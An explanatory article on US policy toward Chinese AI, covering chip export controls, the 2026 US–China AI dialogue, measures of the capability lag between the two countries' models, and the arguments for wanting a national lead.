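# Arguments for a national AI lead and for US–China AI dialogue

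## The two policies and who argues for them

The United States pursues two policies towards Chinese artificial intelligence (AI). It tries to stay ahead by investing at home and denying Chinese firms the chips, chipmaking machines and rented computing that the best AI systems need. It also talks to Beijing about AI's dangers, and has done so through a formal dialogue since September 2026. Supporters of a lead mostly worry about what the Chinese Communist Party could do with the world's most powerful AI. Supporters of talks worry more about accidents, misuse and misread intentions, which can hurt both countries whoever is ahead.

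Each policy can damage the other. A new chip restriction may set back a negotiation, and a chip sale meant to please a negotiating partner may narrow the lead. Even so, many officials and companies support both policies.

### Models, chips and licences

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability that anyone has reached. In this debate, the lead is how far one country's best models are ahead of another's, measured in months or in points on a capability index.

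Developers train a frontier model by running vast amounts of text, code and images through many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months to adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its answers. Running the finished model takes chips too. The processing power for both is called compute, and a country short of it trains fewer and smaller models and can run fewer copies of them. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the American company that makes the Claude models, treats compute as the main ingredient of AI development. It is also the easiest ingredient to police, because chips have to be made in factories, whereas algorithms spread through papers and the people who know them, and data is very easy to copy.

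Very few factories can make the chips that train frontier models. Nvidia, in California, designs most of them, and AMD is its nearest American rival. Both leave the manufacturing to TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC depends on ASML, a Dutch firm and the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits on silicon. Anthropic credits the democracies' advantage in compute to export controls and to innovation at Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*. A newcomer would have to reproduce the whole chain. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecoms analyst, accepts that this is hard. He names the most advanced lithography machines as China's remaining bottleneck in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, an article in the state-run Global Times.

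An export control is a licence requirement rather than an outright ban. A company that wants to ship a listed item must first apply to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department. BIS nearly always refuses applications under a presumption of denial, but may well approve them under case-by-case review. In January 2026, the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip though not the company's best, moved from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for applicants that meet extra security conditions, as a BIS spokesperson explains in WFTV's *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*.

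The controls also cover goods abroad. Before November 2026, according to The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), exporters of advanced AI chips needed a licence for about 40 countries, and for any destination if the customer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China. A Chinese firm therefore could not avoid the licence requirement by taking delivery through a foreign subsidiary, but it could still rent time on chips that someone else owned in a third country. A new rule of November 2026 is meant to close this gap.

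Containment means the whole effort to slow a rival's AI, and restricting hardware is only part of it. A country can lose its lead in models even if it exports no chips. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers to huge numbers of questions, and the weaker model acquires much of the stronger one's ability. A company may also publish a model's parameters, which makes it an open-weight model. Anyone can then run or alter it, and licensing authorities cannot recall it.

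Dialogue also comes in several kinds. In Track 1 dialogue, governments talk officially and can make commitments. Track 2 brings together academics, retired officials and company researchers, who can float ideas that a minister could not because they can't commit anyone to anything. Track 1.5 mixes officials with outside experts. The dialogue of September 2026 is Track 1. It comes with an incident channel, a standing line for one government to warn the other of a serious AI accident or attack. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reported that the next exchange was due by November.

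The American name for the dialogue could mislead readers. President Trump's administration calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, and the White House said that Xi Jinping, China's president, had agreed to the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The administration uses the term for the technology in general, including the chips now on sale, whereas "superintelligence" elsewhere usually means a machine far more capable than any human.

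### How the lead became policy

In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a plan for Chinese AI to draw level with the most advanced countries by 2020 and lead in some technologies and applications by 2025. By 2030 China would be "the world's primary AI innovation center", in the wording of DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan, up from a target of 150 billion for 2020. The plan openly calls for building a first-mover advantage and protecting national security. It also says that China lacked original results in basic theory, core algorithms, key equipment and high-end chips, so an American planner could learn from it both what China was aiming for and where it was weakest.

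By the end of the decade, Congress had its own inquiry under way, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt. In March 2021 the Commission reported that the United States was unprepared for competition in AI, and it recommended staying at least two generations ahead of China in the most advanced chips. (A generation is one step in manufacturing technology, usually two or three years.) At the Commission's summit that July, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, described the stakes as surveillance on a vast scale, autonomous disinformation, and rivals who dominate supply chains and use that dominance to coerce others (Sullivan 2021, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*).

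Fourteen months later, Sullivan gave up the fixed margin in a speech to the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), which Schmidt founded to carry on the Commission's work. SCSP had just released a report calling an American defeat in the technology competition plausible. Sullivan (2022) said in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* that Washington had until then used a "sliding scale" on which it needed to stay only "a couple of generations ahead". On such a scale, China may buy better goods whenever the frontier moves. For foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, he now wanted "as large of a lead as possible". Three weeks later, the Biden administration issued its first sweeping controls on chips for China.

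Sullivan presented restriction as one of four pillars, beside investment, talent and alliances, but gave it a larger role than before. He said sanctions had reduced Russia to using chips from dishwashers in military equipment, and concluded that export controls could wear down an adversary as well as protect a lead. He later explained the change in attitude in an essay for *Foreign Affairs*, writing that Washington had long seen China as a copycat a few steps behind and had assumed that the US lead was durable, perhaps even self-sustaining.

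Sullivan's 2022 formula was about chips, while the debate in 2026 is about a lead in AI models. A lead in chips produces a lead in models only to the extent that Chinese developers cannot smuggle chips, rent them, or make up for having fewer with more efficient methods. Sullivan also gave no number for the lead, so an official ordered to make it as large as possible cannot tell when a control has done enough or what would be worth trading away.

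### Who stands where

Almost all Americans in this debate want American AI companies to do well, but they differ on whether to widen the gap with China by holding it back. The table sorts the main parties by their position on this and by whether their case includes talks with the other government.

| | Dialogue is part of the case | Dialogue is absent or secondary |
|---|---|---|
| Seek a large lead, by denial if need be | The Treasury wing of the Trump administration; Anthropic | Congressional critics of chip sales (the nearest fit) |
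| Do not seek a large lead by denial | Beijing's official line; arms-control advocates; those who want a halt | Chip sellers; the Commerce wing of the Trump administration |

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent is the clearest example of someone who supports both policies. In a speech on 10 November 2026, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the two countries would keep competing for AI supremacy and should meanwhile exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Within a week, the administration published the rule on rented computing. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), oddly states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, although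 the bureau is part of the Commerce Department.

That wording came out of a public dispute. Bessent had complained that Treasury, State, Defense and the US Trade Representative had for months wanted restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore company through which Chinese firms gained access to Nvidia chips. He explained the delay by saying "Commerce has the pen", which Lotz (2026) used as a headline in *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*. The Korea Times' *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (2026) adds, citing The New York Times, that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had resisted tighter limits on the more advanced chips. By May 2026 his department had also approved the sale of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, according to a congressional committee figure reported by WFTV. Commerce officials would probably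 object to their place in the table, since they can point to the security conditions on those licences and they regard the worldwide adoption of American technology as itself a form of leadership.

Nvidia has an obvious interest in selling its chips. Jensen Huang, its chief executive until he resigned in November 2026, drew criticism from both parties for supporting looser chip rules, as UA.News' *US tightens controls on AI technology exports* reports. The critics in Congress, whom The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* describes as China hawks in both parties, fear that Beijing will use the H200 to strengthen its military. Their campaign concerns what America sells and doesn't rule out talks, so no one here fully fits the top right-hand cell of the table.

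Anthropic argues that AI will soon be powerful enough to let authoritarian governments repress their citizens on an unprecedented scale and to shift the balance of power among nations. It wants tighter export controls, better enforcement and curbs on distillation, which it says could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. According to HODL FM, a cryptocurrency news site, Anthropic also claims that such a lead would improve the chances of working with China on safety. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, would combine the lead with pacing, a deliberate slowing of AI progress so that safety work can keep up. These policies would also hamper Anthropic's Chinese competitors, which doesn't refute its argument but is a reason to treat its estimates with some care. *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in ChinAI, a newsletter on Chinese AI, objects to the company's certainty and compares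 its papers to religious dogma held without considering contrary evidence.

Arms-control advocates cite the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow negotiated arms limits while each still feared the other. Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison made this argument for AI in 2023. Arms-control advocates care less about the size of the lead than about whether both governments accept limits that each can check. Others go further and want to halt AI development. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, think that superhuman AI built with present methods would kill everyone, whichever country built it. On this view, a lead has little value and an agreement that includes China is essential.

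Beijing officially opposes American export controls and supports talks on AI. In *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026), foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun accuses Washington of stretching the idea of national security and abusing export controls. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi, in Shenzhen on 19 November, called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. But the 2017 plan and China's own export restrictions suggest that it also wants to be first. In December 2024 it banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in semiconductors and weapons. Analysts widely saw the ban, since suspended, as retaliation for American chip controls, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban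 on export of critical minerals* (2026).

Third countries do not fit the table, because few of them can seek a lead and none can take part in the bilateral dialogue. They are concerned about access and having a voice. Kumari (2026), writing from New Delhi in *AI slow down*, warns that they may have to live within systems built on decisions they did not make. For example, the November rule imposes new licence requirements on chips for Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil because the US government fears the chips will be diverted to China.

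The parties in the left-hand column otherwise agree on very little, and they often differ over what should come first and what conditions to attach. Anthropic would secure the lead first and expects cooperation to become easier afterwards. Bessent pursues restrictions and talks in the same fortnight. On the Chinese side, He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization told Global Times that Washington must take concrete steps to deal with the "negative factors" it has introduced, so he treats some easing as a condition of good relations. Kumari quotes Trump as saying "Whoever wins AI wins", and when Trump agreed to the incident channel in September, he added that he was reluctant to accept new guardrails that might endanger the American lead. Even the Treasury wing favours restriction only up to a point. On 20 November Bessent said that older Nvidia chips needed no further curbs.

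### December 2026

As of early December, both policies are advancing. BIS released its rule on 16 November, and The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gave its effective date as 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, whose departments had helped draft the rule, sat beside Trump at the meeting, and China's readout included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision, though TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor this. China has threatened countermeasures against the chip rule. It has also extended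 the suspension of its minerals ban, but only to 27 January 2027, and the wider trade truce expires on 10 January. Trump and Xi are due to meet before then, for the fourth time in 2026, at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026).

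## How to measure the lead

In late 2026, the best Chinese models are about six to seven months behind the best American ones by the most common measure. The gap is 18 points on one well-known index, 3 per cent on another, and more than tenfold in chips. These numbers measure different things, so a government that wants a larger lead, or thinks it can safely trade some of it away, has to know which measure it is relying on.

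### Epoch's index and the open-weight lag

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score models. Each covers only a few skills, so Epoch AI, an American research group, combines dozens of them into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 on this scale, and OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.

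To turn scores into a lag, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model on a given day and counts back to the last day when the best American model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. It repeats this for every day since 2023 on which both countries have a score. Through the end of 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. In a newer comparison, GLM 5.3, from the Beijing company Z.ai, is six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

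Epoch AI also tracks how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. In May 2026 it reported that the lag since January had averaged four months, or 8 points. Its earlier estimate was three months and about 7 points. Because nearly all the leading Chinese models have been open-weight and the American frontier is closed, this lag is often used as a proxy for the national one, though an imperfect one. If Chinese labs are starting to keep their best models proprietary, as Anthropic believes, the open-weight lag overstates how far China is behind. If an American company released the best open-weight model, the lag would understate it.

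Both lags also depend on release dates. If an American company spends six months testing a finished model before releasing it, the measured lead may shrink even though the company is no less capable.

### Turning points into months

The best score on Epoch's index rises by about 14.5 points a year, which gives a simple conversion:

lag in months = 12 × gap in points ÷ points gained per year

At 14.5 points a year, a gap of 6 points is 12 × 6 ÷ 14.5, or about 5 months. If progress doubles to 29 points a year and Chinese developers speed up enough to stay 5 months behind, the gap grows to 12 points. The gap in ability can therefore grow while the lag in months stays constant. If progress instead slows to half its original rate, a developer who stays 5 months behind is only 3 points behind.

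The pace of AI progress has already nearly doubled. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90 per cent acceleration to April 2024, around when companies began to build reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A seven-month lag equalled about 4.5 points at the old pace and equals about 8.5 at the new one.

The conversion assumes that the frontier rises smoothly, but it doesn't. On 20 April 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6, which scores 151.6 in the table that Epoch AI published in May. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scores 159.4. At 14.5 points a year, the gap of nearly 8 points equals about six and a half months. Counting back by Epoch's method gives five months, because American models were still at Kimi's level until Google released Gemini 3 Pro in mid-November 2025. Epoch also compares an 8-point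 gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart. Roughly the same number of points can therefore mean five months or eight and a half, so the data aren't precise enough to give a lag to the nearest month. The scores are also uncertain, with a 95 per cent range of 148 to 159 for Kimi K2.6.

### Government tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing office in the US Commerce Department, runs its own evaluations of Chinese models. It borrows a method from school exams, item response theory, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

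p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability (θ) equals a task's difficulty (δ) succeeds half the time. CAISI fits the θ and δ values that best match all the results, then rescales ability so that each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten.

In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) gave the Chinese model 800 points and GPT-5.5 1,260. A gap of 460 points multiplies the odds by about 14, so on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time. DeepSeek's model performed about as well as GPT-5, then eight months old. The company's own choice of benchmarks had put it level with American models only two months old. The scores that CAISI obtained suggest why the two estimates are so far apart:

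| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (PUMaC 2024) | 96% | 96% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 96% | 90% |
| Repairing real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 74% |
| Abstract puzzles, not public (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 46% |
| Rewriting programs in another language, not public (PortBench) | 78% | 44% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 32% |

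Developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident, and DeepSeek's model did much worse on the two tests whose questions are not public. But training on public questions can't be the whole explanation, because the hacking challenges are public and the gap is widest there. The mathematics problems are also too easy to separate the best models.

The choice of test probably also explains the most favourable estimate of China's position. Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence calculated on 5 October 2026 that the best Chinese model was only 3 per cent behind on LiveBench, a benchmark of questions, puzzles and tasks, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year. *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1, against 83.4 for Anthropic's best model. Lea called this comparable performance and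 a reason to doubt that American supremacy could last, though he cautioned that such rankings shift. Only three of the top 15 models were Chinese. Tom's Hardware found a wider gap on the Intelligence Index, a broader measure from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, where Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese entry, scored 47. The company had recently changed its method, which slightly lowered Chinese scores, but that would hardly explain a gap of 18 points.

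CAISI has a stake in the answer. According to NIST, its parent agency, the office evaluates Chinese models as directed by President Trump's AI Action Plan and works to advance American leadership in AI. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda, and notes that an independent index shows a roughly constant gap where CAISI shows a widening one. This is a good reason to check CAISI's estimates against other measures, and so far they hold up fairly well. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June, was about level with GPT-5.2 from December 2025. That six-month lag is close to Epoch's figure. CAISI also chose its tests for DeepSeek before seeing any results. The change from eight months to six is weak evidence that China is catching up, because the lag falls whenever a strong Chinese model comes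 out and grows again until the next one.

GLM-5.2 was even closer in hacking, where CAISI judged it similar to Claude Opus 4.6, a model only four months older. Yet on ExploitBench, where models build attacks on the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, GLM-5.2 scored 21, while Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given to selected partners in April, scored 57. American models had improved so quickly in the spring that a four-month lag meant a score well under half as high.

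In the summer, the UK's AI Security Institute joined CAISI to test the next big Chinese release, Moonshot's Kimi K3. The model beat GLM-5.2 on offensive cyber tasks but was still far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The evaluators also gave it access to a simulated, deliberately vulnerable company network and had it attempt a 32-step attack. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

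*America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, claimed that Moonshot's K3 matched Anthropic's most advanced system. Even Moonshot's own results don't support that. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) counted 12 wins for K3 over Claude Fable 5 on the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published. K3 did rank third on Artificial Analysis's index on its release, so it was much closer to the frontier overall than in hacking.

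### Compute

Developers need chips before they can train models, so a gap in compute is a better guide to next year's lead than to today's. Anthropic relies on two estimates by other researchers. The first, based on the product plans of Nvidia and Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, is that Huawei will produce 4 per cent as much processing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027.

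The estimate compares what two companies make in a year, which is only a rough guide to the chips each country has. The ratio exaggerates the American advantage because Nvidia sells to the whole world and Chinese developers also use Nvidia chips they have bought, smuggled or rented. It also leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, which understates that advantage. The estimate counts total processing performance, a measure of raw arithmetic that ignores memory, although China's inability to make high-bandwidth memory at scale is one of its worst bottlenecks.

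The second estimate, from Anthropic's paper, is that the United States will have access to about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightens its restrictions further, so it does not measure today's gap. *China’s AI runs on American chips*, from 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast on AI risk, gives a current ratio of roughly 16. Tighter controls would be unlikely to reduce the advantage from 16 to 11, so the two figures presumably count different chips or different users. Either way, the advantage is more than tenfold, but the evidence doesn't justify much more precision.

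China can be only half a year behind with so much less compute partly because returns to compute diminish. Each further step in ability takes several times more compute, as ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* explains, so even a very large advantage in chips gives a modest lead in time. The other reason is that Chinese labs learn from American ones, through distillation and other channels. ChinaTalk estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help. The lag doesn't measure how many copies of its models each country can run.

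### Talent, electricity and data

Many people accept that Chinese models are behind but still expect China to win, for example because it has more engineers or power stations. In December 2026 Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, sorted these expectations into six claims. Three concern AI's inputs (talent, electricity and data) and three concern its outputs (commercial use, open-weight use and spread through the economy). She asks whether each advantage could carry China past the United States if American companies slowed down for a while, which is a narrower question than whether it makes China strong.

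Qian measured the retention of talent by tracking 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, and found that 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Her sample is larger than the handful of famous returnees usually cited, such as Yang Zhilin, who took a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and founded Moonshot in Beijing. Chinese labs pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones and have less compute for experiments, and at the end of 2025 DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff. But Qian's sample includes only people who had already moved to the United States, so it doesn't measure how many younger researchers never leave China. 80,000 Hours reports that more and more of them are staying. More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China, so this trend could matter a good deal over ten years, though it would matter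 much less during a slowdown of a year or two.

China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. Qian points out that it generates less per person and that industry uses almost two-thirds of the total. Neither fact matters much, because a government can choose to direct power to data centres. Her better argument is that electricity is useless for AI without chips. Cheap power lets Chinese companies run less efficient chips, but they don't have enough chips of any kind. The electricity advantage is real but currently unused, and it would become important if China made or bought many more chips.

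The case that China has a data advantage rests on its surveillance system and on foreign companies' poor access to Chinese websites. Qian distinguishes two stages of training. In pre-training, a model learns from large amounts of general text, and labs in both countries draw mostly on the same internet, of which Chinese makes up about 1.1 per cent. WeChat and other big Chinese platforms block crawlers, and Chinese companies have little reason to share data with one another. In post-training, developers improve the model with specialised tasks and feedback. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, estimates that post-training took about 5 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and projects that it will take 55 per cent by late 2026, while pre-training's share falls from 67 per cent to 7 per cent. Raw data from cameras and chat apps is of little use in post-training, and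 China's industry for producing specialised data is young. The evidence is clearly against a Chinese data advantage, at least for general-purpose models.

### Sales, downloads and diffusion

China is behind in commercial use. Its six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours. Doubao, the chatbot of TikTok's owner ByteDance, has about 380 million users a month, while ChatGPT has more than twice as many a week. More than 1,100 language models compete in the Chinese market, and Lea thinks a price war could keep the industry unprofitable until 2030, The Business Times reports. Low prices attract customers, but the savings vary. CAISI compared the cost per solved task of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53 per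 cent lower to 41 per cent higher than GPT-5.4 mini's.

China's strongest claim to a lead is in open-weight models. CAISI itself thought that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it was released. Alibaba's Qwen models have been downloaded more than 700 million times, and other developers have built over 180,000 models on top of them, according to Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. The same paper describes Chinese models as becoming the default for poorer countries that want AI under their own control, because the smaller ones run on local machines and keep data in the country. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* finds that Chinese models are spreading in the United States too. Osaji (2026), in *China Is Running a Different AI Race*, considers this deliberate, arguing that Beijing promotes cheap, open and easily exported models because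 it expects power to come from wide use as well as from having the strongest model. Download counts can overstate use, though, because downloads are free and one user may make many of them. Anthropic also observes that businesses still adopt open-weight Chinese models less than closed frontier ones.

The strongest argument against measuring the lead by models at all is that national power depends less on inventing a technology first than on diffusion, its spread through the economy. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that technologies such as electricity raise a nation's power when thousands of ordinary businesses learn to use them, which takes decades and a large supply of competent engineers. Germany led in chemistry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States became the dominant economy, which Ding attributes to its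 success in spreading machine tools and mechanical engineering across many industries.

Others apply similar reasoning in China's favour. A scholar published by Harvard Kennedy School, drawing on a paper with Meg Rithmire, calls diffusion the end game and argues that excellence in language models doesn't automatically carry over to factories and robots. Diffusion in those areas requires local governments that act on central guidance, state investors, manufacturers willing to try humanoid robots on the factory floor, and a large home market, all of which China has. Anthropic ranks model intelligence first but concedes that China could make up for weaker models by deploying them faster and selling them cheaply around the world.

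But a country that can spread AI through its economy may still fail to do so, and Ding himself has argued that China is worse at spreading technology than at inventing it. The revenue and user figures don't show that China has pulled ahead in diffusion so far, although they cover little of what happens in factories. If China did pull ahead, a US lead of six or seven months in models would do little to make up for it, because a factory can run well on last year's model. The diffusion argument is much weaker for hacking and weapons, where a government could use a new ability within weeks of getting it and a few months' head start might be enough to do serious damage.

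## What a lead is meant to secure

American advocates give several separate reasons for wanting a lead, and each requires a lead of a different size. A lead of a few months may be enough to repair software before attackers learn to exploit it. Persuading Beijing to stop competing with the democracies would require a lead so large and lasting that China had no hope of catching up.

### How the case developed

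Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the most dramatic case for a national AI lead in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most mental work at least as well as the most capable people, to lead quickly to superintelligence. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argued that whoever had superintelligence would completely dominate those without it.

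That October, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published "Machines of Loving Grace", a mostly hopeful essay about what AI could do for health and prosperity. It also proposed what he called an entente, a coalition of democracies that would gain a clear advantage in powerful AI and use that advantage to win other countries over. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026), he credited the idea to a draft from RAND, an American research institute. A second essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, covered the dangers. It was published on 26 January 2026, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) previewed it.

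In May 2026, Anthropic turned these ideas into a policy programme by describing two scenarios for 2028, the year by which it expects AI to be transforming economies and armies. In the first, Washington has closed the loopholes in its chip controls and curbed distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the gap is growing. When an American company releases a much more capable model, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. In the second, Washington has left the loopholes open, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Beijing makes up the difference by adopting AI faster at home and selling it cheaply abroad.

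The lag in the second scenario is close to today's, so Anthropic is warning mainly about what happens if the present gap persists while AI becomes much more powerful. It gives no reason to think that a 12-month lead would be enough and an eight-month lead would not.

### First access to new abilities

The best evidence for the value of a small lead is Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's April 2026 model. It can find software flaws without human help and combine several into an attack. According to Anthropic, the model helped the makers of the Firefox browser fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) could have used it to break into American infrastructure before anyone had repaired the flaws.

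This argument assumes that a new model can find flaws that existing defences miss, that its owner can act on them quickly, and that the rival will need longer than that to build an equivalent. All three assumptions are plausible with a lead of a few months, because software makers can fix a lot in that time. But the benefit ends when the rival catches up, so the leader has to keep producing better models. Anthropic accepts this and objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line.

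The benefit also isn't automatic. The Firefox team gained from Mythos only because Anthropic, the private company that had first access, chose to share the model. Organisations that are slow to install repairs gain much less. The example also fits badly with Anthropic's own second scenario, in which democracies develop the technology first but have no security advantage over China in AI. Anthropic presumably assumes that China's faster adoption would cancel out the head start, but the months after April suggest that a head start is worth having.

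Anthropic makes a similar claim about weapons. It expects that a government could field new abilities in targeting or drone coordination within weeks, and says China's military already buys DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. In September 2026 Amodei went further and wrote that Chinese developers with a lead could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

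Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, a post in his newsletter on AI and education, objects that Amodei leaves out most of the steps between a better model and a better drone force, such as designing the aircraft, finding the minerals, building factories and training units. He asks what a lead would let one country do to another, and whether it would survive the next model release. These questions are hard for Amodei to answer about drones, because an army can improve its existing drones with new software but has to build any additional ones. Hacking has far fewer physical steps, and Bauschard's own example of a gap that would matter is a cyberattack that the victim can't detect, counter or recover from.

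### Rules and norms

Anthropic also argues that the political systems where the most advanced AI is built will shape the rules for everyone else. In its first scenario, a commanding lead makes the United States and its allies more attractive partners. More partners mean a larger market for American AI and a larger coalition for writing rules, and the coalition helps extend the lead.

Having the best models may not win a country the most partners, because governments and companies also care about price and about keeping control of their data. In Anthropic's second scenario, Huawei and Alibaba spread data centres through poorer countries by offering cheaper models that are good enough. A country that wants to set rules abroad therefore needs foreigners to use its AI, and a modest lead in models that lasts for years would probably help more than a large one that customers can't afford. According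 to Transformer, David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, defined winning as a world that runs on American technology. That aim doesn't require any particular lead in models.

Open-weight models limit this argument further. Users can strip the safeguards from a published model, as Anthropic itself points out. If the best open-weight models are only a few months behind the frontier, the leader's rules protect people from determined misusers for only those months.

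### How months could become years

A lead in AI may also speed up research in other fields. Anthropic expects advanced models to shorten development times in semiconductors, biotechnology and advanced materials, so that the leader pulls ahead in all of them. Aschenbrenner applies the same idea to weapons, imagining billions of automated scientists who work day and night and make a century of military progress in less than a decade.

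He compares the result to the Gulf War of 1991, when he estimates the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq in technology. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the ground war lasted 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

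The calculation behind this is simple:

technological lead, in years of progress at today's pace = lead in calendar years × speed-up

If a century of progress takes a decade, progress is ten times faster than usual, and a lead of two to three years is worth 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress. Anthropic's target of 12 to 24 months would be worth 10 to 20 years. Today's lead of six or seven months would be worth only five or six years, which is useful but far smaller than the technological lead in the Gulf War. A lead of only months could be decisive only if progress sped up much more than tenfold. Aschenbrenner considers this possible in an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better AI systems so quickly that a few months separate human-level from vastly superhuman ones.

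Many AI experts consider a tenfold speed-up plausible. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts. More than half of them gave at least an even chance that, within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks, technology would be advancing more than ten times faster. These are opinions about conditions that nobody has experienced.

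Advocates also expect the lead to grow. Anthropic argues that more chips allow more experiments, which produce better algorithms. As models do more of this research themselves, a lead in compute becomes a lasting lead in AI. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei fears such a runaway advantage and wants to ensure that no authoritarian country gets it first. In an early sign of this process, Axios reported in January 2026 that AI was doing 90 per cent of the programming for Anthropic's products. But Amodei warns that writing all the code is very different from doing a software engineer's whole job.

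Two things could stop a lead from growing in this way. The first is physical production. Rendall and colleagues cite sceptics such as the political scientist James Fearon, who point out that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and manufacturing. Aschenbrenner answers that robots will build the factories too, so his argument depends on a revolution in robotics as well as in research.

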